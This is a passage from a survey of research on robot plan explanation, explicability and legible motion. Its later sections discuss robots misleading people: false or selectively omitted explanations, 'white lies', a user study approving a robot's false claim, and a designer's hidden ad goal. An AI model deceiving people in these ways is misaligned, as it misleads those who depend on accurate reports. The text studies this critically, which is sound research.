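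On the other side, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) tested explanations of policies, the rules of behaviour that a program learns by trial and error. Participants often preferred complete explanations of reasonable size to contrastive ones, and did no worse with them. The size of the complete explanation may account for some of the disagreement between studies. When the complete explanation is short, a contrastive one saves little time and can leave out a fact the listener needs.

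### Too much detail, or too little

The alternative a person names also indicates how detailed her picture of the task is. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) builds a method on this idea. In its example, a Mars rover surprises its operator by driving back to its lander before it goes to observe a sandstorm. The rover could tell most operators that it needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes without interruption. It could tell its lead designer just which battery pack it is carrying, since she knows which packs are too weak. If the rover mistook an ordinary operator for the designer, it would give her the pack's serial number, which would be correct but would not explain the trip to her.

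In a simplified rover problem, the rover must have its battery above 75% to sample a rock, so it recharges at the lander first. The operator proposes that it drive straight to the rock. The rover assumes that she may be unaware of up to four facts, three about battery levels and one about storage, and it considers models that leave out various combinations of them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps only the models in which her proposal would work. In the example there are six.
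2. Of these, it keeps the ones that leave out the most, here two. An explanation that works for a less detailed model also works for the more detailed versions of it.
3. It looks for the cheapest set of missing facts that makes her proposal fail in both. Here the fact about the 75% threshold is enough.

The last step is hard when she proposes several alternatives. Each missing fact rules out some of them, and finding the lowest-cost set of facts that rules out all of them is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per alternative ruled out. Its explanations have at most about ln k times the minimum cost, where k is the largest number of alternatives that a single fact can rule out.

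How much an explanation can be shortened varies between domains. In rover problems with four alternatives to rule out, the shortest explanation changed about 11 entries in the person's model, while explaining everything would have changed 193. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the shortest explanation changed 136 of 221 entries. The tests measured length and computing time, but did not check whether people understood the explanations.

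Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a Fetch robot putting away groceries. The robot asks a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. When a naive user asks why it doesn't do this itself, the robot explains that it cannot reach the shelf. When an expert suggests a particular grip, the robot explains that gripping the jar near the bottom would make its arm hit the table.

The method works only if the person's model is incomplete but not wrong, and Sreedharan and colleagues leave mistaken models to future work. The corridor supervisor's model is mistaken. The explanation also has to show that her alternative would fail, but her alternative, the long corridor, would get the robot to its destination, only less efficiently.

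### Words the person does not share

The robot may also lack the person's concepts, especially if it has learned its own internal representations. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) start from a list of concepts that people supply and train a classifier to detect each one. In one example, from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program plans to jump over a skull on the way to a key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it doesn't walk left or attack the skull. Walking left fails because the move requires that there be no skull on the left. Attacking works in a version of the game with an added attack action, but it costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left.

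To explain a failure, the program lists every concept that is absent in the situation where the action failed, since any of them could be the missing condition. It then samples situations where the action succeeds and crosses off each concept that is absent in any of them. Whatever remains may be a real condition. If nothing remains, the program reports that the list of concepts is too short to explain the failure. Sreedharan and colleagues also calculate the probability that a remaining concept is a real condition, which accounts for errors by the classifiers.

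They warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily feed her confirmation bias. Suppose the supervisor supplies the concept "well lit" but not "wide", and all the narrow corridors in the building happen to be dark. The robot fails to enter a narrow corridor, and every corridor it can enter is well lit, so "well lit" remains as the explanation. Because the list of possible explanations is not empty, nothing indicates that a concept is missing. The probability doesn't reveal this either, since it measures how well a concept fits the samples, and "well lit" fits them perfectly. If she already suspected that the robot has trouble seeing in the dark, the explanation will seem to confirm it.

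The explanations help when the list of concepts is good. Of 20 students who compared explanations of a failed action, 19 preferred the one that named the missing condition to a shorter one that only identified the failed action. In a second test, students played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After each invalid move, one group saw the missing condition in words and the other saw a picture that highlighted the important regions. The 23 players given words finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 given pictures took 134. Other graduate students had supplied the concepts for this game, so the words probably suited the players. The test does not show how someone with a different vocabulary would do.

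### A goal nobody mentioned

When the supervisor is mistaken about the robot's own goal, as in the charging-station example, the robot can tell her the goal once it realises her mistake. The case is harder when the goal that shaped the robot's behaviour belongs to someone else.

*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) presents an example in which the third party is the designer. A robot has to reach a flag in as few steps as possible, and a human operator approves its route. The designer wants the operator to see advertisements along the way. Before the task starts, the designer turns the robot to face left and narrows the direct passage with boxes, so that the shortest remaining route passes the ads. The robot can truthfully explain that it only fits through wide spaces, which makes its route optimal. But this explanation leaves out why the boxes are there. Even explaining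 the robot's whole model would not help, because the robot's goal does not include showing ads.

Caglar and colleagues add two parts to the usual explanation. The first gives the corrections the person needs to see that, in the current environment, every optimal plan also achieves the designer's goal. The second is a counterfactual, which describes a change to something under the designer's control, such as the direction the robot faces at the start, that would have allowed an optimal plan without the ads. A counterfactual may not exist, for instance if the designer never had to change anything. Further true facts can invalidate these explanations, as they can minimally complete ones. Caglar and colleagues expect that an outside system working for the user would have to produce the explanations, because the designer may prefer to hide the goal. In their benchmark tests, the search took 8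 to 76 seconds, compared with less than half a second for a minimally complete explanation.

An experiment tested the idea on 120 people recruited online, in three groups of 40. In each of six scenarios, a robot recommended a route that passed ads, and the participant either accepted it or chose another. Three scenarios offered one alternative without ads. The other three also offered a route that the robot could not get through. One group received no explanations, one received the robot's explanation, and one received both the robot's and the designer's. Pay was fixed and each ad took three or four seconds, so avoiding the ads was in the participants' interest.

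| | No explanation | Robot's explanation | Robot's and designer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the impassable route (three options) | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

People who learned about the designer's goal trusted the designer significantly more than either of the other groups did. They also trusted the robot more than people without explanations did, and more than people who heard only the robot's explanation, though this last difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Yet they avoided the ads far less often than the group that heard only the robot's explanation. With two options, 18.3% of their choices were free of ads, compared with 55.8% in that group. With three options, 9.2% were, compared with 35%. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations.

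The participants' comments suggest that the designer's explanation addressed what confused people. One person who received only the robot's explanations understood them but wrote, "I didn't understand why the robots would always choose the way that had ads." People in the designer group mentioned the ads more often and described them as the designer's aim. One of them called the way the designer fitted the ads into the robot's path "pretty smart". Part of the increase in trust may be better understanding, since one item on the trust questionnaire asks how predictable the designer's choices are. But this group also gave higher ratings when asked directly how much they trusted the designer.

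Their choices are harder to interpret. Some participants apparently took the stated goal as an instruction. One wrote that the robot had to pass the ads because "otherwise you might be failing the brief", and another was unsure whether to avoid the ads or see them. Caglar and colleagues think a few seconds of advertising was too small a burden to set participants' interests against the designer's, and they suggest increasing that burden or paying people for speed. Until someone runs that version, it's unclear which participants understood the designer's goal and didn't mind it, and which mistook it for their own task.

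## How can a plan chosen to be expected turn out to be expected by nobody?

When several people watch the same robot, it can choose a plan that none of them expects, even if it knows exactly what each of them believes. Suppose Ann and Ben are watching a robot that can take route X, Y or Z. Ann believes the routes cost 1, 9 and 4, and Ben believes they cost 9, 1 and 4. The true costs are 3, 3 and 6. The designer averages Ann's and Ben's beliefs to get a single assumed model for both. In that model the routes cost 5, 5 and 4, so the robot takes Z, which has the highest true cost, while Ann expects X and Ben expects Y.

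| Route | True cost | Ann's belief | Ben's belief | Average belief | Score for Ann | Score for Ben | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Z has the lowest cost in the averaged model, so the robot takes it. Ann expected X and Ben expected Y, so Z surprises both of them. The robot incurs a cost of 6, when a route with a cost of 3 would have surprised only one of them. The averaged model is misspecified for both people, even though every number that went into the average was right.

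A good defence of Z is that its average inexplicability score is 3, while X and Y each average 4. A plan's average score is its average cost minus the average of the lowest costs that Ann and Ben each see. The amount subtracted is 1 for every plan here, so the plan with the lowest cost in the averaged model always has the lowest average score. Z also limits the worst case, since nobody's score for it is above 3.

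The answer therefore depends on whether a plan can be partly expected. If a score of up to 3 counts as explicable, Z is explicable to both observers. If the limit is 2, Z is explicable to neither, but X is explicable to Ann.

The robot's own cost also matters. If one point of average score is worth w units of the robot's cost, the total is 3 + 4w for X and 6 + 3w for Z, so Z is better only when w is above 3.

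### Learning what people expect

In practice, pooling usually happens when a robot learns expectations from data. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that people make sense of a robot by assigning each of its actions to a task, such as collecting a sample or storing it. If a rover drives to a square and straight back, the return trip fits no task and gets an empty label. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions with a non-empty label. The robot learns to predict the labels with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence using its neighbours. The planner uses the predicted explicability to guide its search.

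One test used a robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks are heavy and take more effort to lift, but they look the same as the light ones. The plan that takes the least effort may therefore include extra steps that make no sense to a person watching.

The training data were hand-labelled plans for 23 problems, and Zhang and colleagues do not say who labelled them. Swapping the names of the blocks expanded these plans into about 15,000 training samples but added no new human judgments. In the test, 13 people watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems, all chosen because the cost-optimal plan was likely to look odd. They gave a label to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the cost-optimal plans. Their overall ratings averaged 9.65 out of 10 for the explicable plans and 6.92 for the cost-optimal ones.

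These people clearly preferred the explicable plans. But the robot's predictions can be rough even when there is no disagreement among the people labeling plans. In a simulated rover problem, where a fixed rule supplied the labels instead of people, the predicted scores mostly fell between 50% and 150% of the true ones.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start from an explicit human model. They showed 20 licensed drivers a total of 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car and asked them to mark each action as explicable or not. Four drivers judged each plan, which gave 159 scores. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes.

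For six of the questions, the designer built the majority's answer into the human model. He left out the other two because opinion was split. Those majorities ranged from 15 of the 20 drivers to all 20, with 19 dissenting answers in total. The number of drivers who agreed with the whole model could have been as high as 15, if the same few people dissented each time, or as low as one, if each dissent came from a different driver.

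For the question about four-way stops, the most common answer in the published tally differs from the one reported in the text. If the tally is right, the model contradicts the answers of 15 of the 20 drivers.

A majority vote on each fact can go wrong in the same way as averaging costs. Suppose three supervisors each believe that only one of three corridors is clear, and each thinks it is a different one. All three expect the robot to arrive. But for each corridor, two of the three supervisors think it is blocked, so in the majority's model every corridor is blocked and the robot cannot arrive, which none of them believes.

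Kulkarni and colleagues used the human model to generate the plans people should expect. They then measured the distance from each of the car's plans to the nearest expected plan in three ways, comparing the plans' actions, the links where one action sets up the next, and the states they pass through. They fitted a regression model to predict the drivers' scores from these distances. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores for the car, and 75% for a robot that delivers parcels and drinks.

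The planner searched for plans with good predicted scores on 13 new driving problems. Ten people gave these plans higher average scores than the lowest-cost plans on all 13 problems, although the explicable plan cost more in seven. The two plans could differ by as little as signalling before a lane change instead of after it. The delivery robot carried a drink and an electronic device on separate trips because people disliked seeing them on the same tray.

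### What a pooled score says about one person

The high figure for the car suggests that the drivers mostly agreed. The distances depend only on the plan, so the regression predicts the same score for all four drivers who judged it, and any disagreement among them counts as error. If Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the fit on individual scores, disagreement can explain at most about a tenth of the variation for the car and a quarter for the delivery robot. But the training plans included both sensible and strange behaviour, and people agree more easily when telling those apart than when choosing between two reasonable routes.

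A learned score can therefore show which actions nearly everyone finds odd, such as the late signal, but not which people are puzzled. A score of 0.5 may mean that everyone finds half of the actions strange, or that half of the people find all of them strange.

A plan that people understand well on average can still confuse one of them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants gave no label to 2.7% of the actions in the explicable plans. The average would be the same if 12 of the 13 participants understood every action and the other could not account for about a third of them.

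How the designer asks for people's opinions also affects which plan the robot chooses. If Ann and Ben say only whether they expected each route, X and Y each get one vote out of two and Z gets none, so the robot chooses X or Y. If they rate the routes out of 10 and take off a point for each point of inexplicability, X and Y average 6 and Z averages 7, so the robot chooses Z. Scores based on labelled actions fall in between, because each label is a yes or a no but both observers can expect parts of a long plan. Such a plan can beat one that either of them would have predicted in full.

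### Exaggerating too much

Even with only one observer, a robot can also end up with a plan nobody expects if it takes a good idea too far. The clearest example comes from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the robot's goal early. Explicable planning usually assumes that the observer knows the goal. Here she doesn't, so the robot tries to reveal it through its movement. When reaching for the right-hand of two objects, for instance, it might swing its arm further to the right than necessary.

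In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, gave a method for computing such movements. They assume that the observer expects efficient motion, with a cost C based on the squared speed along the path, so that the most predictable movement is a straight reach. When the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for a goal G is proportional to

exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G),

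where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point and P(G) is how likely she thought G was beforehand. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. The program starts from the straight reach and changes it a little at a time to raise the score.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that with two goals, the score can keep rising forever. This is because the cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The model then only compares how far the robot now is from each goal, however bizarre its movement has been.

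Suppose the objects are at positions −1 and 1 on a table and the hand starts level with 0. The odds in favour of the right-hand object depend on the difference between the squared distances to the two objects. That difference is 2² − 0² = 4 when the hand is at position 1, 4² − 2² = 12 at position 3, and 11² − 9² = 40 at position 10. By this measure, the robot's intention becomes clearer as the hand goes far past the object. A real observer would probably think the robot was broken or going somewhere else, but the model assumes it is reaching for one of the two objects. This misspecification does no harm near the straight path but a great deal far from it, and the optimisation moves the hand far from it.

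Their remedy is a limit β on the cost of the movement, which they call a trust region. The lowest possible cost is fixed, so the limit also caps the movement's inexplicability score for an observer who knows the goal. To find where to set the limit, they made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, with β ranging from the minimum (the predictable path) to 320. Each participant watched one slow video and stopped it as soon as they were confident of the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored 0. Of 320 people recruited online, 297 gave usable data.

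The limit, β, had a significant effect. Every path with a β of 20 or more was more legible than the predictable path, and the best average came at 40. The score did not fall significantly after that, even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that it would. At 320, people either guessed right at the start or waited until the end, so the stopping times gave little information about the middle of the movement.

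They therefore ran a second study, in which 90 people saw the first half of the movement, then named a goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher at 40 than at 0 or 320. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison with 320, which does not fit the reported t of 2.43 and is probably a misprint. The clearer result is that people who saw the most exaggerated path were much more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

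The evidence for a limit is good, but it comes mainly from a follow-up that Dragan and Srinivasa designed after the first measure failed to show the drop, and it concerns a dot on a screen. They warn that nobody knows which movements people find predictable for a real arm with many joints, so the designer would have to estimate C as well as β.

Moderate exaggeration does seem to help. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a more recent method that lets the designer set legibility on a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). This avoids maximising legibility by default, but the designer still has to know which setting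 suits the observer.

### Different seats, different views

Even a well-judged exaggeration may be invisible from where a person is standing. If the robot swings its arm to the right, someone facing it sees the swing clearly, while someone at the side of the table sees the arm move slightly nearer or further away. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the movement and the goals onto the observer's field of view and calculates legibility there. With several observers, the movement has to be legible in each one's projection.

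Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a region of the room that she can see and calculate legibility only on the part of the path inside it. The robot maximises a weighted sum of the observers' legibility scores. In one simulation with a single observer, the path that would be most legible to someone who could see the whole room curved away from the other goals and largely out of her view. Its legibility to her was 0.333, compared with 0.440 for a straight line. A path computed for her view scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line, because staying in view longer also meant heading more towards the wrong goals.

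Yammanuru and colleagues' method still over-optimises, and its paths became more extreme the longer the search ran. Their observers are also formulas like those Dragan and Srinivasa used, with known, fixed fields of view, so the scores show what the method achieves if the observer model is right.

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni simulated a restaurant in which a robot waiter heads for one of two tables. They computed a separate path for each of five seats at one table and, for comparison, an ordinary legible path that ignored what anyone could see. In an online study, 300 people watched videos from every seat and used a slider to indicate which table they thought the robot was approaching. From the seat with the poorest view, the ordinary path to the diner's own table was visible 25% of the time, and the path computed for that seat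 was visible 43% of the time.

People with a partial view inferred the goal correctly for longer when the path was computed for their seat than when it was computed for someone else's. How much worse they did with another person's path depended more on what they could see of the room than on how close they sat to the targeted seat, which Taylor and colleagues had considered as a possible predictor. A robot therefore cannot assume that people sitting near each other will interpret its path the same way.

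The usual way to handle a group is again to average. Faria (2023, *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*) defines a movement's legibility for a group as its mean legibility across the people in it. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021, *Understanding Robots*) report from simulations and a user study that movements chosen using this mean are more legible to the group on average.

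Averaging legibility across people can also hide one person's confusion. Suppose one movement has a legibility of 0.9 for one person and 0.3 for another, while a second movement has 0.55 for both. A robot that maximizes the mean would choose the first movement, whose mean is 0.6, even though it would confuse the second person.

In Faria's example, a cafeteria robot moves a jug of water straight towards John's glass. Mary is standing next to him, and each thinks the robot is about to fill their own glass. Both move their glasses to help and knock them together. One person's misreading is enough to cause the collision, which suggests that a robot in this position should pay more attention to the person who understands it least than to the group's average understanding.

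### Whom to plan for

Tailoring a plan to one observer makes sense when only she has to act on it. A robot waiter can take the path that is clearest from its customer's seat, since a diner at another table loses little by misreading it for a few seconds. Tailoring is riskier with John and Mary because both are holding out glasses and have to act on the plan.

A compromise works when people's expectations are already similar or when small surprises don't matter much. It also suits a robot that cannot talk. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that limits on communication sometimes rule out explanations. Where the robot can explain, they recommend an explicable plan instead if it is close to what people expect and those people are busy with critical work or would need several corrections.

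Ann's and Ben's expectations are far apart, and explaining is the better choice for them. The robot can take route X, which Ann already expects, and tell Ben that X and Y each cost 3. Ben then knows of no better route than X, and neither does Ann if she overhears. By explaining these two facts, the robot avoids route Z, which costs 3 more than X.

The robot could not have justified Z in this way. Ann believes that X costs 1 when it actually costs 3, and she would prefer X to Z both before and after any correction. The same holds for Ben and Y. No true statement about the costs would make Z the best route for either of them, so the robot could tell them only that it chose Z as a compromise.

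## How can the robot or the person become confident without good reason?

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, but it is guaranteed to work only if the person's real mental model is in the completion set.

Let q be the probability that the supervisor's actual model is outside the robot's set of possible models. The conformant explanation then works with a probability of at least 1 − q. It may also work for a model outside the set, for instance if the supervisor's unforeseen mistake concerns another floor, but this isn't guaranteed. An explanation with robustness r below 1 works with a probability between r(1 − q) and r(1 − q) + q. If r = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that is between 0.72 and 0.82.

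The robot's calculation leaves q out, and q can be large even when the designer is careful. Suppose the designer marks a few entries as uncertain and treats 20 others as certain. If each of the 20 has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about this supervisor, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so q is about 0.18.

The tests by Sreedharan and colleagues cannot show how large q is with real people, because they built each completion set around the simulated person's true model. They do suggest that marking every possible precondition and effect as uncertain would shrink q. The robot could then start with almost no knowledge of the person, as long as it knew the names of all the actions she might expect. But each additional precondition or effect marked as uncertain doubles the size of the set and may add a hedge to the explanation. The set would also still exclude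 the model of a supervisor who expects the robot to use a freight lift that the designer never thought of.

### A true answer that ends the conversation too early

Asking questions does not remove this problem. Suppose the corridor robot is unsure only whether the supervisor has heard about the rubble in the short corridor, which it gives a probability of 0.5. It is wrongly certain that she thinks the middle corridor is clear, and it plans to go that way. When it asks, "Did you know the short corridor is blocked?" she truthfully says yes.

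| | Short corridor | Middle corridor | Her answer would be | Score of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate without the news | clear | clear | no | 2 |
| Candidate with the news | blocked | clear | yes | 0 |
| Her actual mental model | blocked | blocked | yes | infinite |

Her answer rules out the candidate model without the news. The robot's plan is optimal in the remaining one, so the robot concludes that nothing needs explaining and sets off. The robustness of saying nothing has risen from 0.5 to 1, yet she believes the robot is heading into a pile of rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues use a similar exchange to show how a question lets the robot stop early, but in their example the commander's real model is in the set.

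Her answers to questions of this kind can't show the robot its mistake. The completion set contains every combination of the uncertain entries, so any full set of yes-or-no answers fits exactly one candidate. A robot with four uncertain entries will be certain of one model out of sixteen after four questions, whatever she replies. If it instead asked which way she expected it to go, she would name the long corridor, which neither candidate in the table predicts.

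### More evidence for the wrong hypothesis

A robot that learns about a person by watching her may also grow more confident while its estimate stays wrong. Suppose it counts how often the supervisor asks for an explanation, and it considers two hypotheses: she works from the old floor plan and will ask on 60% of trips, or she has an up-to-date map and will ask on 30%. In fact her map is up to date for only part of the building, and she asks on 50%.

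Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each new observation. Every request doubles the odds in favour of the old floor plan (0.6/0.3 = 2), and every trip without a request multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. After 100 trips with 50 requests, the total factor is

2⁵⁰ × (4/7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794.

If the robot began with even odds, it now favours the old floor plan by 794 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Another hundred trips with the same proportion of requests would raise the odds to about 630,000 to 1. The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly to accurate data, but neither hypothesis is true.

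Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where such beliefs end up. When one of the hypotheses is true, the probability gathers on it as data accumulate. When none is, Berk showed that under certain conditions the probability still becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the options considered and on how the data really arise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much richer families of hypotheses. The probability gathers near the ones with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true rate p and a hypothesised rate h, this divergence is

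p × ln(p/h) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

At p = 0.5, the KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% one. The difference, about 0.067 per trip, adds up on average to a log-likelihood ratio of 6.68 over 100 trips, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 794 in favor of the 60% hypothesis.

The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth when the real rate is about 44.7%. Berk showed that when hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, their probabilities need not settle. Here the odds would drift at random, and given enough time the robot would keep switching between being nearly certain of the old floor plan and nearly certain of the new map.

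The robot could notice that something is wrong by checking how well the winning hypothesis fits the data. If she really asked on 60% of trips, 50 or fewer requests in 100 trips would happen only about 3% of the time. The odds don't show this because they only compare the hypotheses with each other.

### Room for "none of my hypotheses"

One way to add such a check is to include a hypothesis that all the others are wrong. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) does this for a person watching the robot. She holds several models of the robot, each with a probability, plus one called M⁰, which represents the possibility that the robot's real model is none of the others. M⁰ gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the robot acted at random, and she normally starts by thinking M⁰ improbable.

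A behaviour is explicable in this account if it leaves the probability of M⁰ low. Suppose the supervisor is 99% sure that only the long corridor is clear and gives the remaining 1% to M⁰, under which each corridor has a likelihood of 1/3. If the robot takes the long corridor, the probability of M⁰ falls to about 0.3%. If it takes the middle one, which has a likelihood of 0 under her own model, the probability of M⁰ rises to 100% and she concludes that she does not understand the robot. Without M⁰, she could not update her beliefs in this second case, because Bayes' rule would require dividing 0 by 0.

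M⁰ also corrects a result in Dragan and Srinivasa's work, where reaching movements kept coming out as more legible the more exaggerated they became. Their observer gives M⁰ no probability. When M⁰ is included, a bizarre path mostly persuades her that the robot is doing something else.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this on people recruited online. Participants read that an office robot might fetch coffee, pick up mail or have some other task. The pictures they saw included a plant and a bin that the instructions never mentioned. One group saw the robot take a roundabout path that made the mail unreachable. Older definitions of legibility would treat this path as strong evidence that it was fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers counted said it was doing neither. In a group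 that saw a sensible path, 28 of 31 correctly said it was fetching coffee.

The result supports including M⁰, but it does not show how often people think of a third goal on their own, because the instructions and the clutter both encouraged them to. Sreedharan and colleagues did this deliberately because they consider the setup closer to a real office.

In their account, the person has this option but the robot does not. The robot still has to know which models she is considering and how probable she finds them. Mathematically, though, a robot could use the same option. In the example of the 50 requests, it could add a "none of these" hypothesis, under which the supervisor might ask at any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely beforehand, and give it a starting probability of 1%. After 100 trips, the robot would still favour the old floor plan over this hypothesis by about 52 to 1. After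 400 trips with the same proportion of requests, it would favour "none of these" by about 4 to 1. Without the added hypothesis, it would by then favour the old floor plan over the new map by about 400 billion to 1. So the option works, but the robot would be wrong and confident for a few hundred trips first.

### Behaviour that confirms a false belief

A robot that tries to meet the person's expectations may make her more confident without good reason in the same way. Suppose she knows about the short corridor and is 79% sure that the middle one is blocked too. She gives a 20% chance that the middle corridor is clear, which is the truth, and a 1% chance to M⁰. If the robot takes the long corridor, she becomes 99.6% sure that the middle one is blocked, because she thinks the robot would have used it if it were clear. If the robot takes the middle corridor, she becomes 98.4% sure that the middle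 corridor was clear.

M⁰ ends up at 0.4% after the long route and 1.6% after the middle one, so a planner that only minimizes M⁰ will choose the long route. That route has a higher plan cost and makes her nearly certain of something false, only to avoid a small amount of surprise.

Sreedharan and colleagues write that explicable behaviour can count as deception, because it reinforces a person's incorrect ideas about the robot, and that one could defend it as a white lie meant to ease the interaction. They also describe a stricter version, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to the person's expectation. They call this lying by omission, since the person keeps her false beliefs but the robot does nothing it wouldn't otherwise have reason to do.

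### Explanations that remove a useful doubt

Explaining the plan can also mislead her, because an explanation only moves her model towards the robot's. Suppose the supervisor knows that the middle corridor has just collapsed, but the robot's model still marks it as clear. The robot plans to go that way and tells her that the corridor is clear. If she believes it, the plan becomes optimal in her model and the explanation is complete by definition, but now neither of them knows about the danger. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that interaction with the person could improve a faulty robot model, but model reconciliation as they define it changes only the person's model.

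A true explanation may also leave the supervisor too confident in the rest of her map. Suppose the robot knows that the long corridor has collapsed, but she does not. The robot can justify taking the middle corridor, at a cost of 6, without mentioning the long one, which would have cost 9 even if it were clear. She rightly accepts the plan. Later she sends a colleague down the long corridor, because the robot did not mention a problem there when it explained the state of the building. The explanation was minimally complete for her question about the robot's route, but she also relied on it to judge whether the long corridor was clear.

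The researchers who developed these methods raised the ethical problem themselves. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which introduced the approach, notes that a planner could give explanations it knows to be false if its corrections did not have to agree with its own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) explored this possibility in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*. Chakraborti adds at the end that all the paper's scenarios come directly from algorithms Chakraborti developed as a student, with slight changes.

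In one study, 147 people imagined a search-and-rescue team after an earthquake. Of these, 49 had a human teammate, 48 had a robot teammate, and 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate. In one scenario, a winding route puzzles a teammate, and an honest explanation would have to list several piles of rubble. A single false statement, that a certain door is blocked, would explain the route just as well. About 60% of the people with a robot teammate thought it was fine to say this. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared except among those with a robot teammate.

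People were more favourable to an accurate explanation that the planner had not used in its reasoning. Only 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it. Across all the scenarios, people were split between those for and those against misleading a teammate. They were asked whether it is fine to give untrue information, but not whether it is fine to receive it. People may be less tolerant when they are the ones who don't know about the rubble.

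In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, the published version of the study, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) compare the robot with a doctor who withholds information from a patient. They point out that support for this practice has fallen among both doctors and patients, and ask what a patient consents to if the doctor will not tell the whole truth. Similarly, a robot's user could agree in advance to short explanations, but she cannot agree to the omission of a particular fact without hearing it. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues add that people are less guarded when they do not realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling their beliefs.

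### Do explanations make people accept wrong decisions?

Recent studies suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept a decision but are much less reliable at helping them spot a bad one. Most of them concern AI advice on a screen, and none tests model reconciliation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people AI advice either as one combined recommendation or split by type of input, with or without an explanation in words. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one. That drop was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a moderate fall in overriding to a slight rise. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People performed better with explanations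 because they agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right.

Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch, like a supervisor who changes her mind about the middle corridor. When the AI wrongly contradicted participants who had no experience with AI, a text explanation led them to switch 73.3% of the time. Among participants with AI experience, bar charts misled people most often, at 59.0%. The experienced group also switched slightly less often when they were wrong and the AI was right (47.1% against 51.0%), so experience did not simply make people better judges.

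The content of an explanation also affects whether people's confidence is justified. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted as correct were wrong. It was 41.9% when they saw a language model's reasoning and 43.6% when they saw a summary of it. The share was much higher for explanations that argued only in favour of the answer, and lowest for those that gave points for and against. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so the differences between types of explanation are more informative than the figures themselves. A minimally complete explanation resembles the one-sided type, because it contains only what supports the plan.

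Explanations may also affect confidence more than accuracy. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. But in another task, people agreed most with correct predictions and recovered best from wrong ones when they saw explanations. So a robot's explanation could help a supervisor catch its mistakes if the task lets her check the explanation.

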